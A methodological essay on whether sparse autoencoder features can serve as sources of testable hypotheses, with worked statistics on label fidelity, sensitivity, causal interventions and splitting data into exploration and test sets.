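Another commenter in the thread suggested that a poor score might be harmless, because the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from people's. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would lose points on a benchmark labelled by people, but it would be a better guide to what the model will do. This is a real possibility for hypotheses about models, but it doesn't help much with hypotheses about headlines and readers, where the human concept is what matters.

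Some features have odd boundaries. One feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. A researcher who relied on the label would have taken it for a feature about living rooms in general.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs miss concepts, using artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was the sum of a few of 3,200 directions, some far more common than others. Of the four types of SAE they trained on this data, three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, although the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. SAEs may do better or worse on real activations,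 but the result is worrying for discovery because rare concepts are presumably the ones an analyst is least likely to think of unaided.

They also tried SAEs in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values. On a real language model, these scored 0.69 at probing with few features, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. If a probing score barely changes when much of the SAE is random, it is weak evidence of how well the SAE has divided up the concepts. This weakens any argument for or against SAEs that rests on probing results.

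Peng and colleagues advise annotating the texts directly. This keeps a feature with odd boundaries from corrupting the final test, but it doesn't recover the true hypotheses that the feature causes the analyst to miss.

In an invented example, a fifth of all headlines contain a concept that raises clicks, and an analyst who marked the concept perfectly would expect an effect three standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The SAE's feature fires on a random half of those headlines and on nothing else. The expected effect then shrinks to about two standard errors, because the feature marks fewer headlines and some of the unmarked ones also contain the concept. The chance of passing a test at the 5% level drops from about 85% to about 52%. If the feature fails, nobody names the concept or checks it properly.

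Bad features hurt discovery, mostly by reducing the number of true hypotheses the tool generates. The probing studies suggest that such losses are likely, but we can't estimate their size from these studies. A generator that misses half of the true hypotheses may still be the best available if the others miss more.

### Whether the claim can fail

A sceptic could see the new role as a retreat. People first hoped that SAEs would reveal the true parts of a model's thinking, then that they would at least help with detection and steering, and now they claim that SAEs suggest things to test. Nanda calls the ability to find unknown concepts promising but "a weaker claim alone". Almost anything can suggest a hypothesis, even a dream, and nobody could refute the claim that SAEs sometimes do.

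Peng and colleagues point out that the hypotheses are falsifiable. They are, but that doesn't show that the tool is useful. A program that picked words from a dictionary at random and claimed that each one raises clicks would also produce falsifiable hypotheses, and nearly all would be false or trivial. If all 20 hypotheses from an SAE fail on new data, a defender can still say that the tool did its job by offering them.

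The philosopher Karl Popper allowed scientists to modify a theory after a failure as long as the new version was easier to refute than the old one. By that standard, "SAEs are useful for discovery" is a bad revision. A better one is "On data like these, at least a third of an SAE's top 20 hypotheses will hold up, and more will hold up than a language model gets from reading the same headlines." This claim fails if either part is false, and whoever makes it has to choose the threshold and the comparison method before looking at the results.

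Being good at discovery would not by itself make SAEs important. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the problems that matter most, such as steering, start from known concepts. Nanda agrees that most of the impressive uses of SAEs are in discovery, but is unsure whether discovery should be the field's central focus. A hit rate can inform this disagreement about priorities but can't settle it, because someone could accept every successful hypothesis and still think the effort belonged elsewhere.

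### Whether the origin of a hypothesis matters

According to an old argument, we should not care where a hypothesis came from. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists examine the reasons for believing it. Popper likewise held that how someone gets a new idea is a matter for psychology and has no bearing on whether the idea is valid. The usual example is the ring structure of benzene. The chemist August Kekulé said it came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept it because of how benzene behaves in the laboratory.

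A claim about surprise and clicks is true or false regardless of whether it came from an SAE, a topic model or an editor's hunch. So no one should believe a hypothesis because a feature suggested it, or reject it because SAEs are bad at probing.

But a researcher who can run only 20 tests has to choose 20 hypotheses, and knowing where each hypothesis came from helps with that choice. The philosopher Charles Peirce argued around 1900 that economy should guide which hypotheses scientists test first. Suppose 30% of the hypotheses from one source are true, compared with 10% from another, and a test passes 80% of true hypotheses. Twenty tests would confirm an average of 4.8 true hypotheses from the better source and 1.6 from the worse one. If each test is an experiment with real readers, that difference could determine whether the project is worth running.

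The source of a hypothesis also affects how much to trust a pass. On the same test, 87% of the hypotheses that pass are true with the better source, compared with 64% with the worse one. This is consistent with Reichenbach, because a source's record is ordinary evidence about how often its suggestions are right. A doctor likewise takes a positive result more seriously in a group of patients where the disease is common. However, the record has to come from earlier tests, and for SAEs it is still short.

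### A distinction that came after the results

Peng and colleagues wrote their paper when both the failures and the successes were already public. Wu and colleagues had noted, in discussing the negative results, that supervised methods require the concepts to be known in advance and SAEs do not, but they too had already seen their own results. By the standards of the previous sections, the distinction between known and unknown concepts is therefore an exploratory finding and still needs its own test.

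The evidence for distinguishing discovery from known tasks is thin. Peng and colleagues mainly discuss three tasks where SAEs did badly (detection, steering and making a model forget a topic) and two where they did well (headline hypotheses and explanations of model behaviour). An irrelevant property that each task has or lacks at random would separate the failures from the successes perfectly one time in 16, and someone who considers a dozen such properties has a better than even chance of finding at least one that does. The distinction between discovery and known tasks has a plausible mechanism, which counts in its favour, but some rival distinctions have one too.

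One rival explanation is that SAEs face weaker competition at discovery. Good classifiers for detection have existed for decades, while few people have worked on methods that read 10,000 headlines and propose what drives clicks. SAEs might look good at discovery only until someone builds a better baseline, as happened with the punctuation. Another explanation is how well the SAE fits the data. Movva and colleagues trained theirs on the headlines they were studying, whereas Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues used general-purpose SAEs that others had trained. Smith and colleagues' improvement from extra training on chat data is consistent with this. It may also matter who ran the study. The same five people wrote the position paper and developed the headline method, so they had an incentive to make it work. None of this shows that they are wrong, but an independent test would be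 stronger evidence than another success of their own.

If the distinction is right, SAEs should do better relative to their rivals when users have to find a concept than when they are given the same concept. A study could test this on datasets with hidden faults like the punctuation one. Half of the participants would be told what the fault is and build a detector for it, and the other half would have to find it. Within each half, some would use an SAE and the rest the best alternative. If the SAE users do worse than the others when they know the fault and better when they don't, the result supports the distinction. If they do worse in both halves, the distinction has failed. If they do better in both, SAEs are better than people thought, and the distinction is unnecessary.

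Further results on known concepts will do little to test Peng and colleagues' claim. Jørgensen and Hansen's study came out after the distinction between discovery and known tasks and fits it loosely, since prompting still beat SAEs. But if SAEs had won, that would not have counted against the claim, because Peng and colleagues now allow that SAEs may also do well on known concepts. The main test is on discovery tasks, where SAEs have to do better than other methods of generating hypotheses.

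Marks describes a kind of problem that the distinction works badly for, in which people know the concept but have no data that isolate it. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features without using any examples labelled by gender. The concept was an input, so the distinction gives no reason to expect an advantage for SAEs. Yet Marks expects interpretability tools to be most valuable in this situation, and attributes only about 35% of their expected value to discovering unknown problems. A cruder method, deleting gendered words from the text, later did well on the same task, so the example does not establish Marks's view. More tasks of this kind would show whether SAEs have an advantage when people lack the concept or when they lack labelled data.

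### What a defender has to show

If someone presents an SAE as a hypothesis generator, good reconstruction, clear labels and a high probing score are no longer strong evidence that it is useful. One striking discovery is not strong evidence either, unless they also report how many of the SAE's other suggestions failed. But they do not have to explain away every benchmark on which the SAE loses to other methods.

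Anyone defending SAEs as a discovery tool has to say in advance how often the hypotheses they generate must hold up on data that did not suggest them. Those hypotheses also have to hold up more often, or at a lower cost, than hypotheses from another method given the same data and human effort. A method that only matched a well-written prompt would be hard to recommend. In the thread with Marks, one reply doubted that SAEs would pass this comparison, because some alternatives work without access to a model's activations and without the expense of training an SAE first.

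Finally, the defender has to show that the answers were unknown in Peng and colleagues' sense. An easy check is for the researchers, and perhaps an editor or two, to each write down the 20 concepts they expect to matter before anyone opens the feature list. If surprise is on those lists, the SAE may have been right that surprise matters, but nobody needed the SAE to find that out.

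## Turning a feature into a claim that can be tested

Before counting how many of an SAE's hypotheses hold up, a researcher has to write each one as a claim that a test could show to be false. One feature can suggest three different claims, and evidence for one may give little support to the other two.

Suppose a feature in a chat model's SAE has the label "asks for something harmful". A researcher could test three claims about it. The label claim is that the feature fires on harmful requests and not on others. To test it, the researcher annotates new requests for harmfulness and compares the annotations with where the feature fires. The outcome claim is that harmful requests are associated with some outcome, such as a refusal. To test it, the researcher annotates requests, records the outcomes and regresses them on the annotations. This test doesn't use the feature. The causal claim is that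 the feature affects what the model writes, which can only be tested by intervening on the feature, for example by removing it and checking whether the model refuses less often.

Some features don't suggest all three claims. Movva and colleagues trained their headline SAEs on text embeddings, so the surprise feature has no model output to affect, and there is no causal claim about it to test. An editor could still rewrite headlines to test whether surprise causes clicks.

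### Testing the label

Two numbers describe how well a label fits a feature. Sensitivity is the share of texts containing the concept on which the feature fires. Purity is the share of texts on which the feature fires that contain the concept. (Movva and colleagues call the first of these precision and the other recall, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the firing. Someone who treats the feature as a detector of the concept would swap the names.)

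Published label scores often don't measure sensitivity. In Movva and colleagues' study, the labels had a mean F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.84. For each feature, the researchers computed the score on 100 texts that activated it strongly and 100 that activated it weakly. The score therefore measures how well the label separates strong from weak activation, which is useful for choosing between labels. But the sample excluded texts that contained the concept without activating the feature, so the score can't show how many such texts the feature misses.

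To find the texts a feature misses, a researcher has to annotate texts on which it doesn't fire. In an invented example, a feature fires on 5% of texts. The researcher annotates 200 texts on which it fires and finds the concept in 168, so purity is 84%. Among 1,000 texts on which it doesn't fire, 8 contain the concept. In 10,000 texts, these rates would give 420 texts with the concept where the feature fires and 76 where it doesn't, so sensitivity is 420 out of 496, or 85%. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only eight missed texts. Finding eight is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 16 per thousand texts on which the feature doesn't fire, which corresponds to a sensitivity anywhere from 92% down to 73%.

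Annotation errors can change the estimated sensitivity a lot. If the annotating model wrongly marks 1% of the silent texts, it adds about ten apparent misses and the estimate drops to 71%. Only 18 of the 1,000 texts would then be marked, so a person can check them all in a few minutes.

A label can also be too broad for its feature in a way that activating texts don't show. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) scores labels in four ways, three of which concern firing. For "clarity", a language model writes new texts from the label alone, and the score measures how well the feature's activations separate these from random texts. "Responsiveness" and "purity" use natural texts that the model has rated for the concept. One feature fired on the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". The label scored well on natural texts, but texts written from it did not reliably activate the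 feature, since most sentences about belts don't use the idiom. Writing new texts from a label takes little effort and can catch this kind of mistake.

### When the feature misses texts that fit its label

An accurate description of everything that activates a feature may still not describe when the feature is inactive. If a harmful-request feature activates on only some harmful requests, researchers who study it learn how the model handles those requests, but perhaps little about how it handles the others.

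In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without relying on a label, so a poor label could not cause a low score. They collected 15 excerpts that activated a feature, asked a language model to write ten similar texts, and recorded the share of the new texts on which the feature fired.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts may have been bad imitations, so the researchers mixed some that had failed to activate their feature with real activating texts and judged them without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples,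 compared with 83% of the real ones, so bad imitations explain little of the result.

About 6% of the clearly interpretable features therefore had a serious sensitivity problem. The share among all features may well be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to drop features that fired too rarely to supply 15 excerpts or that stopped firing once the excerpts were cut short. This removed roughly four fifths of the features they had sampled from this SAE, including the rare ones that might matter most to someone looking for surprising hypotheses.

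One known cause is feature absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so a feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra if a more specific algebra feature already does. A reader who sees only the activating texts would probably label the first feature "mathematics" and not notice that it fails to activate on some texts about algebra.

Competition between features is another cause. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active. In the TopK SAEs they trained on GPT-2, a feature that barely makes the top k can drop out when a slight change of wording moves a competitor ahead of it. Common features almost always stayed active. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity was 0.645 with k at 32 and 0.497 with k at 128, even though the larger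 k made reconstruction more accurate. Some of these features may respond to the wording itself, in which case they should switch off when the wording changes.

The two studies disagree about what lowers sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that it fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and rose when more features were active at once. Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect when they held k, the number of active features, fixed, and that a larger k lowered sensitivity for rare features. The studies used different models and mostly different types of SAE, and Huang and colleagues tested rare features that Tian and colleagues partly excluded. Until this disagreement is resolved, measuring a feature's sensitivity directly is safer than inferring it from the SAE's size.

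### From a feature to an outcome

An analyst usually notices a feature because its firing predicts an outcome, and then states the hypothesis in terms of the feature's label. If the label fits the feature well, the concept it describes should predict the outcome too. Movva and colleagues proved a bound, which they call a triangle inequality, on how much the feature and the concept can differ in how well they predict the outcome.

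Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature fires on a text and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be 1 when the text contains the concept, and let $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation score of the concept is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without it:

$$S(C) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C=0]\,\big|$$

The separation score of the feature, $S(Z)$, has the same form. The fidelity term measures how badly the label fits:

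$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{sensitivity},\ \text{purity}\}}{\min\{\Pr[C=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

It is 0 for a perfect label. The result is

$$|S(C) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S(C) \ge S(Z) - \delta$$

The name fits because a triangle's sides obey the same rule. If two points are close together, their distances to a third point can't differ by much. Here, the feature and the concept are the two close points, and the outcome is the third.

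If 500 of 10,000 texts contain the concept, and sensitivity and purity are both 0.84, the feature fires on 500 texts, 420 of which contain the concept. The fidelity term is 0.16 / 0.95, or about 0.17.

That is large compared with real effects. Movva and colleagues list 15 concepts that predicted clicks on new headlines, with their separation scores. The largest score is 0.26, for mentioning photography or images, and the other 14 are between 0.09 and 0.16. If a feature had a separation of 0.16, the bound would guarantee only that the concept's separation is at least −0.01, which is no guarantee because a separation score can't be negative. Using 0.84 for both sensitivity and purity is also the best case. If they differ but still give an F1 of 0.84, the smaller one is below 0.84 and the fidelity term is larger. For a feature with sensitivity 0.5, the term would be above 0.5.

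The worst case is easy to construct. Let half of all texts succeed ($Y = 1$), except where the feature and the concept disagree. The 80 texts with the feature but not the concept all succeed, and the 80 with the concept but not the feature all fail:

| | Texts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and concept | 420 | 210 |
| Feature only | 80 | 80 |
| Concept only | 80 | 0 |
| Neither | 9,420 | 4,710 |

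Texts on which the feature fires succeed 58% of the time, against 49.6% for the rest. Texts that contain the concept succeed 42% of the time, against 50.4% for the rest. An analyst who saw only the feature would hypothesise that the concept raises the success rate by about 8 points, but texts with the concept do about 8 points worse. The separation scores are equal because they ignore direction, so the inequality holds easily even though the hypothesis has the wrong sign. If the signs are kept, the gap is 16.8 points, which exactly equals the fidelity term.

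Real data are rarely this extreme. If the "feature only" and "concept only" texts had the same average outcome, the two separations would be identical, even if the label were poor. But the averages may differ, because the analyst picked the feature for its link to the outcome, and part of that link may come from texts that the label fails to describe.

The bound guarantees something about a feature with a separation of 0.09 only if the label's sensitivity and purity both exceed about 0.91. Few labels are that good, so the inequality is better understood as a reason to look for accurate labels than as a guarantee of the hypotheses they produce.

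Movva and colleagues' experiments support that use. They generated ten labels for each of 20 features that predicted restaurant ratings, then compared the labels that fitted each feature best and worst. For 17 of the 20 features, the better-fitting label predicted ratings better on new reviews. For one feature, the label "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while a vaguer label about the restaurant responding to a complaint explained 0.3%. Anyone who had tested only the vaguer label might have dismissed a useful feature.

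### Testing the concept without the feature

A researcher who annotates fresh texts for the concept can measure the separation $S(C)$ directly and no longer needs the bound. $S(C)$ doesn't involve $Z$, so the quality of the feature doesn't affect this measurement. In their evaluation, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark each new text for each concept, then regressed the outcome on the marks without using any activations.

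The annotator's mistakes now matter instead. Random mistakes usually make a real effect look smaller. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If a model tends to label any lively headline as "surprise", the test may pass because lively headlines get more clicks, even if surprise itself makes no difference. To check the annotations, a person should label a sample of the texts independently, without seeing the outcomes.

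The hypothesis also has to specify what else the regression includes. Movva and colleagues put 20 concepts into one regression, so each coefficient describes a concept's association with the outcome when the others are held constant. In speeches from the US Congress, discussing economic growth had a separation of only 0.01 between the parties, but it significantly predicted party when the other concepts were included. A researcher who tested it alone would probably have found nothing. Both analyses are legitimate, but the hypothesis "Republicans discuss economic growth more" doesn't specify which one should be used to test it.

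When a concept fails its test, the feature's activations can help explain why. If the feature still predicts the outcome on the new data but the concept doesn't, the label probably describes the feature badly. A better label is a new hypothesis and has to be tested on new data. If neither predicts the outcome, the original link was probably due to chance, or something changed between the datasets. Movva and colleagues did a similar analysis for whole sets of features. For restaurant reviews, replacing the 20 features with annotations of their labels lowered the explained variance by 6 percentage points, while for congressional speeches the replacement didn't make predictions worse.

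Passing the test establishes only an association. Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random, so differences between the headlines caused the differences in clicks, but a headline that mentions surprise may also be longer or promise a video. To isolate surprise, an editor would have to write pairs of headlines that differ in little else. Researchers who study a language model can do this easily by editing its prompts, though this tests the effect of the words and doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

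### From an outcome to an effect on the model

Suppose a feature fires reliably on the right texts, and the model tends to give a certain answer when the feature fires. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that these facts do not in general imply that the feature helps to produce the answer, however much data the researcher collects.

In a simple version of their argument, the activation has two numbers that are always equal in natural text, so every activation has the form $(x, x)$, and the output always equals $x$. A regression of the output on the first number gives a slope of 1, which suggests that raising the first number by one would raise the output by one. But the model might compute its output from the second number alone, in which case changing the first would do nothing. Or it might compute three times the second number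 minus twice the first. The output would still equal $x$ on all natural text, but raising the first number by one would lower the output by two. Natural text can't distinguish these models because the two numbers always change together, but an intervention can change one alone.

Guo and colleagues prove that no score computed only from activations and outputs on natural prompts can determine the size or sign of an intervention's effect if the intervention pushes the activation in a direction that natural variation does not cover. To determine either, the researcher would have to rule out some of the possible models on other grounds. In their test sets, which had at most 11 prompts per group, nearly all of a typical steering change lay in directions that the observed prompts did not cover.

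A researcher with access to the model does have other grounds. The weights are available, so it is possible to compute how the output would respond to a small change in the activation. Guo and colleagues define the "attribution" of an intervention as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $H$ is the activation, $F(H)$ is the output (here the log-probability of the right answer), $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the output in every direction. One backward pass through the model per prompt is enough to compute it.

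They compared this with the prediction of a linear probe, a line fitted across prompts that relates the output to the feature's score at the last token. The gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms. The first arises when the response is curved, so the slope of a straight line across prompts differs from the slope of the model's response at any one prompt. The second, an omitted-variable term, arises when things that change together across prompts do not change together in the intervention, as in the two-number example. The third arises when the intervention makes larger changes on prompts where the model is also more, or less, sensitive to them. This can happen when a feature is removed, because the size of the change then depends on how strongly the feature was firing.

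In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical importance score had selected 39 features for this task of naming a country's language. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability to only 0.353, while removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it to 0.403, although the first removal changed the activation four times as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. Someone looking for a "Turkish feature" might not have expected the right answer to become more likely when the lower-ranked feature was removed. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, by a rule that required the gradient-based selection to do better on the task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

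The main experiments cover four pairs of a language model and an SAE on eleven short tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. For features selected by the importance score, the median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient. When the researchers made small changes along features with large probe coefficients, the actual effects matched the attributions almost perfectly. In the harder test of removing single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

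The probe's figure looks worse than guessing, but much of the failure comes from the probe reading only the last token. If a feature fires earlier in the sentence and is silent at the end, the probe predicts that removing it will change nothing, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong direction. They also tried probes that averaged over all positions, which mostly fixed this problem. These probes still overstated the effects and, depending on the model, had the wrong sign relative to the attribution for between 16 and 54% of features. The original percentages therefore partly reflect a weak probe, but a gap remains with a better one. The study looked at only one layer per model, and its tasks have short, known answers, so the figures could differ for a behavior such as refusal.

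The gradient is also limited because it describes small changes. When the researchers pushed features by five times their maximum natural activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half its own size for most of the features selected by the importance score. A gradient is therefore a good way to choose which interventions to run, but testing a claim about removing or amplifying a feature still requires running the intervention at the size stated in the claim.

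### What an intervention can show

The simplest intervention sets a feature's activation to zero. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe what this amounts to: subtracting the feature's direction, multiplied by its activation, from the model's activation at that layer and letting the rest of the model run as usual. A label based on activating texts, they point out, cannot specify what will change when someone does this. (For features whose weights pointed to particular output words, removal changed those words' scores, and nearly always by more than removing a comparable feature did.)

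Even if the feature has an effect, its label may describe that effect wrongly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate the feature match the words that its direction favours in the output. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those favoured words. Among features sampled from every layer of two Gemma models, few scored high on both. Input scores were high mainly in early layers and output scores mainly in late ones.

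One early feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. When amplified strongly, it made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair. Someone who wanted text about hair might never have found this feature by searching for ones that fire on the word "hair".

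When Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores, steering scores on Wu and colleagues' benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 for one of the two layers tested and from 0.387 to 0.470 for the other. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for the same layers, so not all of the improvement over their results came from better selection. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07. The gain from filtering is a reason to state the expected change in the output separately when writing a causal claim, rather than copy it from the feature's label.

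Puri and colleagues' fourth score, "faithfulness", tests whether the label describes the output too. They multiply a feature's activation by several factors, let the model continue random texts and have another model judge how often the concept appears. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, the score is

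$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

or zero if that is negative. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations without the feature and in 55% at the best factor, the score is 0.5. Taking the highest of several shares flatters features with no effect, because random variation alone will often put one of the shares above $R_0$. A confirmatory test should use a factor fixed beforehand.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret when the feature has low sensitivity, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing on texts where it doesn't fire. If a harmful-request feature fires on only a third of harmful requests, removing it can affect at most a third of the refusals, even if it determines the refusal every time it fires. The claim should therefore be restricted to texts on which the feature fires, or the results for those texts should be reported separately.

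### One feature written as three statements

In this invented example, a company runs a chat model that answers questions about home repairs. An analyst browsing an SAE trained on the model finds a feature labelled "the user is in a hurry". In the exploration data, the feature fires more often on requests whose answers lack a safety warning. The three claims could read as follows:

| Claim | Statement | Test | Refuted if |
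|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The feature fires on at least 80% of new requests in which the user mentions being in a hurry, and at least 80% of the new requests on which it fires mention this. | Annotate fresh requests, both where the feature fires and where it is silent. | The 95% confidence interval for either share lies entirely below 80%. |
| Outcome | Among new requests about the same kind of repair, those that mention a hurry get a safety warning less often, by at least 5 percentage points. | Annotate requests for hurry and answers for warnings; regress warnings on hurry and type of repair. | The interval for the drop lies entirely below 5 points. |
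| Causal | On new requests where the feature fires, setting it to zero raises the share of answers with a safety warning by at least 5 points. | Generate answers to the same requests with and without the feature. | The interval for the rise lies entirely below 5 points. |

If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive and the analyst needs more data. The thresholds are judgements about what would matter to the company. Without them, a drop of a tenth of a point would count as a success in a large enough sample.

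Each claim can be false while the others are true. If only the label claim is false, hurried users still get fewer warnings and the feature still affects warnings. But the feature responds to something other than hurry, perhaps short sentences. The company can still act on the outcome claim, because that claim doesn't depend on the feature.

If only the causal claim fails, the company knows that hurried users get fewer warnings but not why the model leaves them out. Other features may carry the same information, so removing one makes little difference. Alternatively, hurried users may ask for shorter answers, and the model may drop warnings first when it shortens an answer. The analyst could test this second explanation without the SAE, by adding "I'm in a hurry" to one set of ordinary requests and only a request for a short answer to another.

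## Holding data back for confirmation

To get held-out data for testing claims like the ones about hurried users, most researchers divide one collection before anyone opens the feature list. The steps then run in this order:

1. Divide the data at random into an exploration set and a test set, keeping related texts on the same side. Lock the test set away.
2. Train the SAE on the exploration texts, or download one that someone trained on other data.
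3. Select features by their relation to the outcome in the exploration set.
4. Write labels from exploration texts, and choose between candidate labels there too.
5. Fix the wording of each hypothesis and the test for it.
6. Annotate the test texts for each concept without showing the annotator the outcomes, and run each test once.

Steps 2 to 4 can share data because all three are exploration. Movva and colleagues used 200,000 restaurant reviews for these steps, another 10,000 to choose settings and a final 10,000 for the test. It still helps to score labels on exploration texts that were not given to the labelling model, because a label usually fits the examples it was based on better than it fits others.

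Training the SAE on the test texts as well is a mild fault. The SAE isn't trained on click data, so it can't select concepts that happened to do well in the test set. But it can fit quirks of those texts, which would make labels look more faithful than they are. Leaving the test texts out has little downside and avoids this problem.

### Why a split works and what it costs

In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) show how badly ordinary statistics can go wrong when the data aren't split. In simulations, they picked the candidate with the highest measured value and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it from the same data. When no candidate had a real effect, the interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate had a strong effect, the figure was 89%, because that candidate nearly always had the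 highest measured value.

Splitting the data solves this problem because the analyst chooses a feature using only the exploration rows, and the test rows are independent of them. An unrelated feature's chance of passing on the test rows stays the same even if it ranked first among 16,384 features in the exploration rows, and however the analyst used those rows to choose it.

The statistician David Cox worked out the cost in 1975, for a simple case that Vovk (2020) restates in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. There are $m$ groups, and only one has a mean above zero. The analyst uses a share $p$ of the data to find the group with the highest average, then tests that group alone on the remaining data. The probability of choosing the right group and getting a significant result is

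$$\Phi\big(\Delta\sqrt{1-p} - k_\alpha\big)\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(v)^{m-1}\,\varphi\big(v-\Delta\sqrt{p}\big)\,dv$$

where $\Delta$ is the true mean in standard errors of the full data, $k_\alpha$ is the cut-off for significance, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. The integral is the probability that the right group comes out on top, and the factor before it is the power of the test on the remaining data. A larger $p$ improves the choice and weakens the test.

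With ten groups, $\Delta = 4$ and a 1% significance level, splitting the data succeeds 54% of the time when a fifth of it goes to exploration, 64% when two fifths do and 53% when three fifths do. A test that uses all the data and corrects for the choice among ten groups would succeed 82% of the time. Cox put the overall efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which is high for a method that lets the analyst choose freely.

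In *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference about Causal Effects* (2016), the economists Fafchamps and Labonne studied a case closer to feature browsing, in which one of 100 hypotheses is true. They carried a hypothesis over to the test half of the data only if it was significant in the exploration half. By their formulas, with 3,000 observations and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, this method finds the true hypothesis about 87% of the time, compared with 98% for a test on all the data that corrects for multiple comparisons. However, the corrected test needs a full count of the comparisons made, and Fafchamps and Labonne doubt that researchers usually keep one.

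Cox also objected that two people who split the same data at random can reach different conclusions. Vovk found that this happens often when the effect is of moderate size. The proposed remedy is to replace p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid when averaged over many random splits. This works when every split tests the same hypothesis. With SAEs, each split may produce different features and labels, so fixing one split beforehand and recording the random seed is more practical.

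### A 50/50 and an 80/20 split compared

Machine-learning researchers often train on 80% of their data and test on 20%, which can be a poor split for confirming hypotheses. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 headline pairs and an SAE with 256 features, 20 of which are really related to clicks. Suppose also that the features are independent, the labels are perfect, and each real effect is five standard errors from zero on the full data. (A concept would have about this effect if, in 1,000 pairs, it appeared in only one of the two headlines and that headline won 58% of the time.) The researcher keeps the 20 features with the strongest link to clicks in the exploration set and tests each one at p < 0.0025, which requires a result 3.02 standard errors from zero.

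| | 50/50 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect in the exploration set, in standard errors | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Real features among the 20 selected | 17 | 19 |
| Real effect in the test set, in standard errors | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Chance that a real hypothesis passes | 70% | 22% |
| Real hypotheses confirmed | about 12 | about 4 |

The 80/20 split produces a better list of hypotheses than the even split but confirms a third as many. Although 19 of its 20 hypotheses are true, its hit rate is about 20%, compared with about 60% for the even split. A low hit rate can therefore result from a small test set as easily as from a bad generator.

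Fafchamps and Labonne also found that an even split had more power than 30/70 or 70/30. In the headline example, a 40/60 split would confirm slightly more than an even one, but the calculation doesn't account for having to train the SAE on the exploration set too. With four times as many headlines, the split would hardly matter, because even 80/20 would confirm 93% of the real hypotheses it tested. This is why Movva and colleagues could test on under 5% of their restaurant reviews but set aside almost a third of their headline pairs.

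### How information leaks into the test

A random split protects the test only if the two sets are independent and the analyst does not use the test set during exploration. Several common mistakes violate one of these conditions without any obvious sign in the results.

If the labelling model is given test texts, it can produce a label that fits those texts unusually well. The label's fidelity then falls when it is scored on unused texts. To rule this out, the researcher can log the texts in every labelling prompt and check the log against the test set.

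Near-duplicates are harder to notice. Upworthy tried several headlines for each article, so two pairs can share a headline, and a random split may put one pair in the exploration set and the other in the test set. Suppose the two sets are equally large and a fifth of the test texts are copies of exploration texts, with the same outcomes. An unrelated feature that reached 3.5 standard errors by luck in the exploration set then has about a 10% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, twice what it should be. Searching for each test text's nearest neighbour in the exploration set will reveal the copies. A result that passes with a random split but fails when the researcher splits by article, author or conversation is also a warning sign.

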